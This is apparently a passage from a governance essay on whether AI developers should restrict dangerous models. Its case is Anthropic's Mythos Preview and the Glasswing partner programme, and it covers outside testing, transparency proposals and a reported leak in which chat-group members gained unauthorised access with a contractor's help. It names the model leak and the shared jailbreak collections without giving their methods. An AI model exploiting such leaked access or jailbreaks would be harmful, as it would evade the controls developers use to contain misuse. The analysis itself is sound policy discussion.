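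Anthropic chose recipients mainly because they were responsible for important software, rather than for how carefully they developed AI. *Project Glasswing* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software, among the launch partners. Several of the partners also compete with Anthropic in AI. Anthropic restricted them to cybersecurity work and did not give them the model's weights, so it could end their access later.

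Anthropic set no date for wider access because it first had to develop safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. It planned to try the safeguards on a less risky Opus model. Willison, the software developer who quoted the passage, found the security risks credible and thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

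Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the interval before the release of Fable, the public version with safeguards, at less than three months. It lasted nine weeks, from April 7 to June 9, and gave defenders a useful head start. Mozilla, for example, reported using Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. But many organisations take longer than nine weeks to install security updates, and smaller ones may not have had anyone working on the problem.

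Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model, as the system card states. Withholding it anyway is better evidence of caution than compliance would have been, but rivals can't count on Anthropic to make the same choice next time.

### Does secrecy weaken outside scrutiny?

A company that restricts a model also controls most of the evidence about it. It can exaggerate the danger to attract customers, or hide a fault and claim that secrecy is responsible. Altman dismissed the promotion of Anthropic's Mythos as "fear-based marketing". *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, was unsure how much of the danger was real. Both men worked outside Anthropic, and Altman was a competitor, but neither doubt was unreasonable when so few people could test the model.

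Outside testing gives readers some reason to trust a developer's risk assessment. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, and used their findings in its risk assessment. This is much better than testing by the company alone, but readers of the system card still depend on Anthropic's account unless the testers can publish their own.

A developer could make selective sharing easier to scrutinise by keeping a public list of what it has withheld. Each entry would give the general subject, the reason for withholding the material, who has seen it and when the developer will review the decision. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each withheld report, a short code that would let anyone check later that the text had not changed. If even the subject would reveal too much, an outside evaluator could keep the list.

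These measures don't fully answer the objection. Independent researchers often find problems nobody asked them to look for, and a small group of approved testers will miss some of these problems. A company that keeps safety evidence private should have to justify that decision more fully as time passes.

### What if a private channel leaks?

Mythos Preview also showed how quickly restrictions on access can fail. A few people in a private chat group reportedly gained access on the day the model was announced. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location partly from information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg reported, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, that they had used the model regularly since then, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the intruders had affected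 its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Lindner thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in. That doesn't follow, since the intruders, members of a chat group, had help from someone with a contractor's access. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a capable intelligence service hadn't got in too.

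The risk of a leak rises with the number of recipients. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 39% with fifty. A broad programme like Glasswing may still be worthwhile because more defenders can fix more software, but its list of recipients would be far too long for sharing a method of making a model more dangerous.

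An imperfect restriction can still delay misuse. A few unauthorised users are much less dangerous than public access, which would include every criminal. A developer that hosts its own model can also shut intruders out once it finds them, but it can't take back a written method or a set of weights that someone has copied. A leader should therefore be stricter about sharing files than about letting others use a model on its servers.

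A sensible rule for written material is to share privately only what the leader could tolerate rivals having within a few months. A jailbreak warning usually meets this test because developers can fix the fault in that time. The Forum's members have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum says this helped improve their models' safety and security. Model weights would not meet the test, because a powerful unaligned model could be just as dangerous a few months later.
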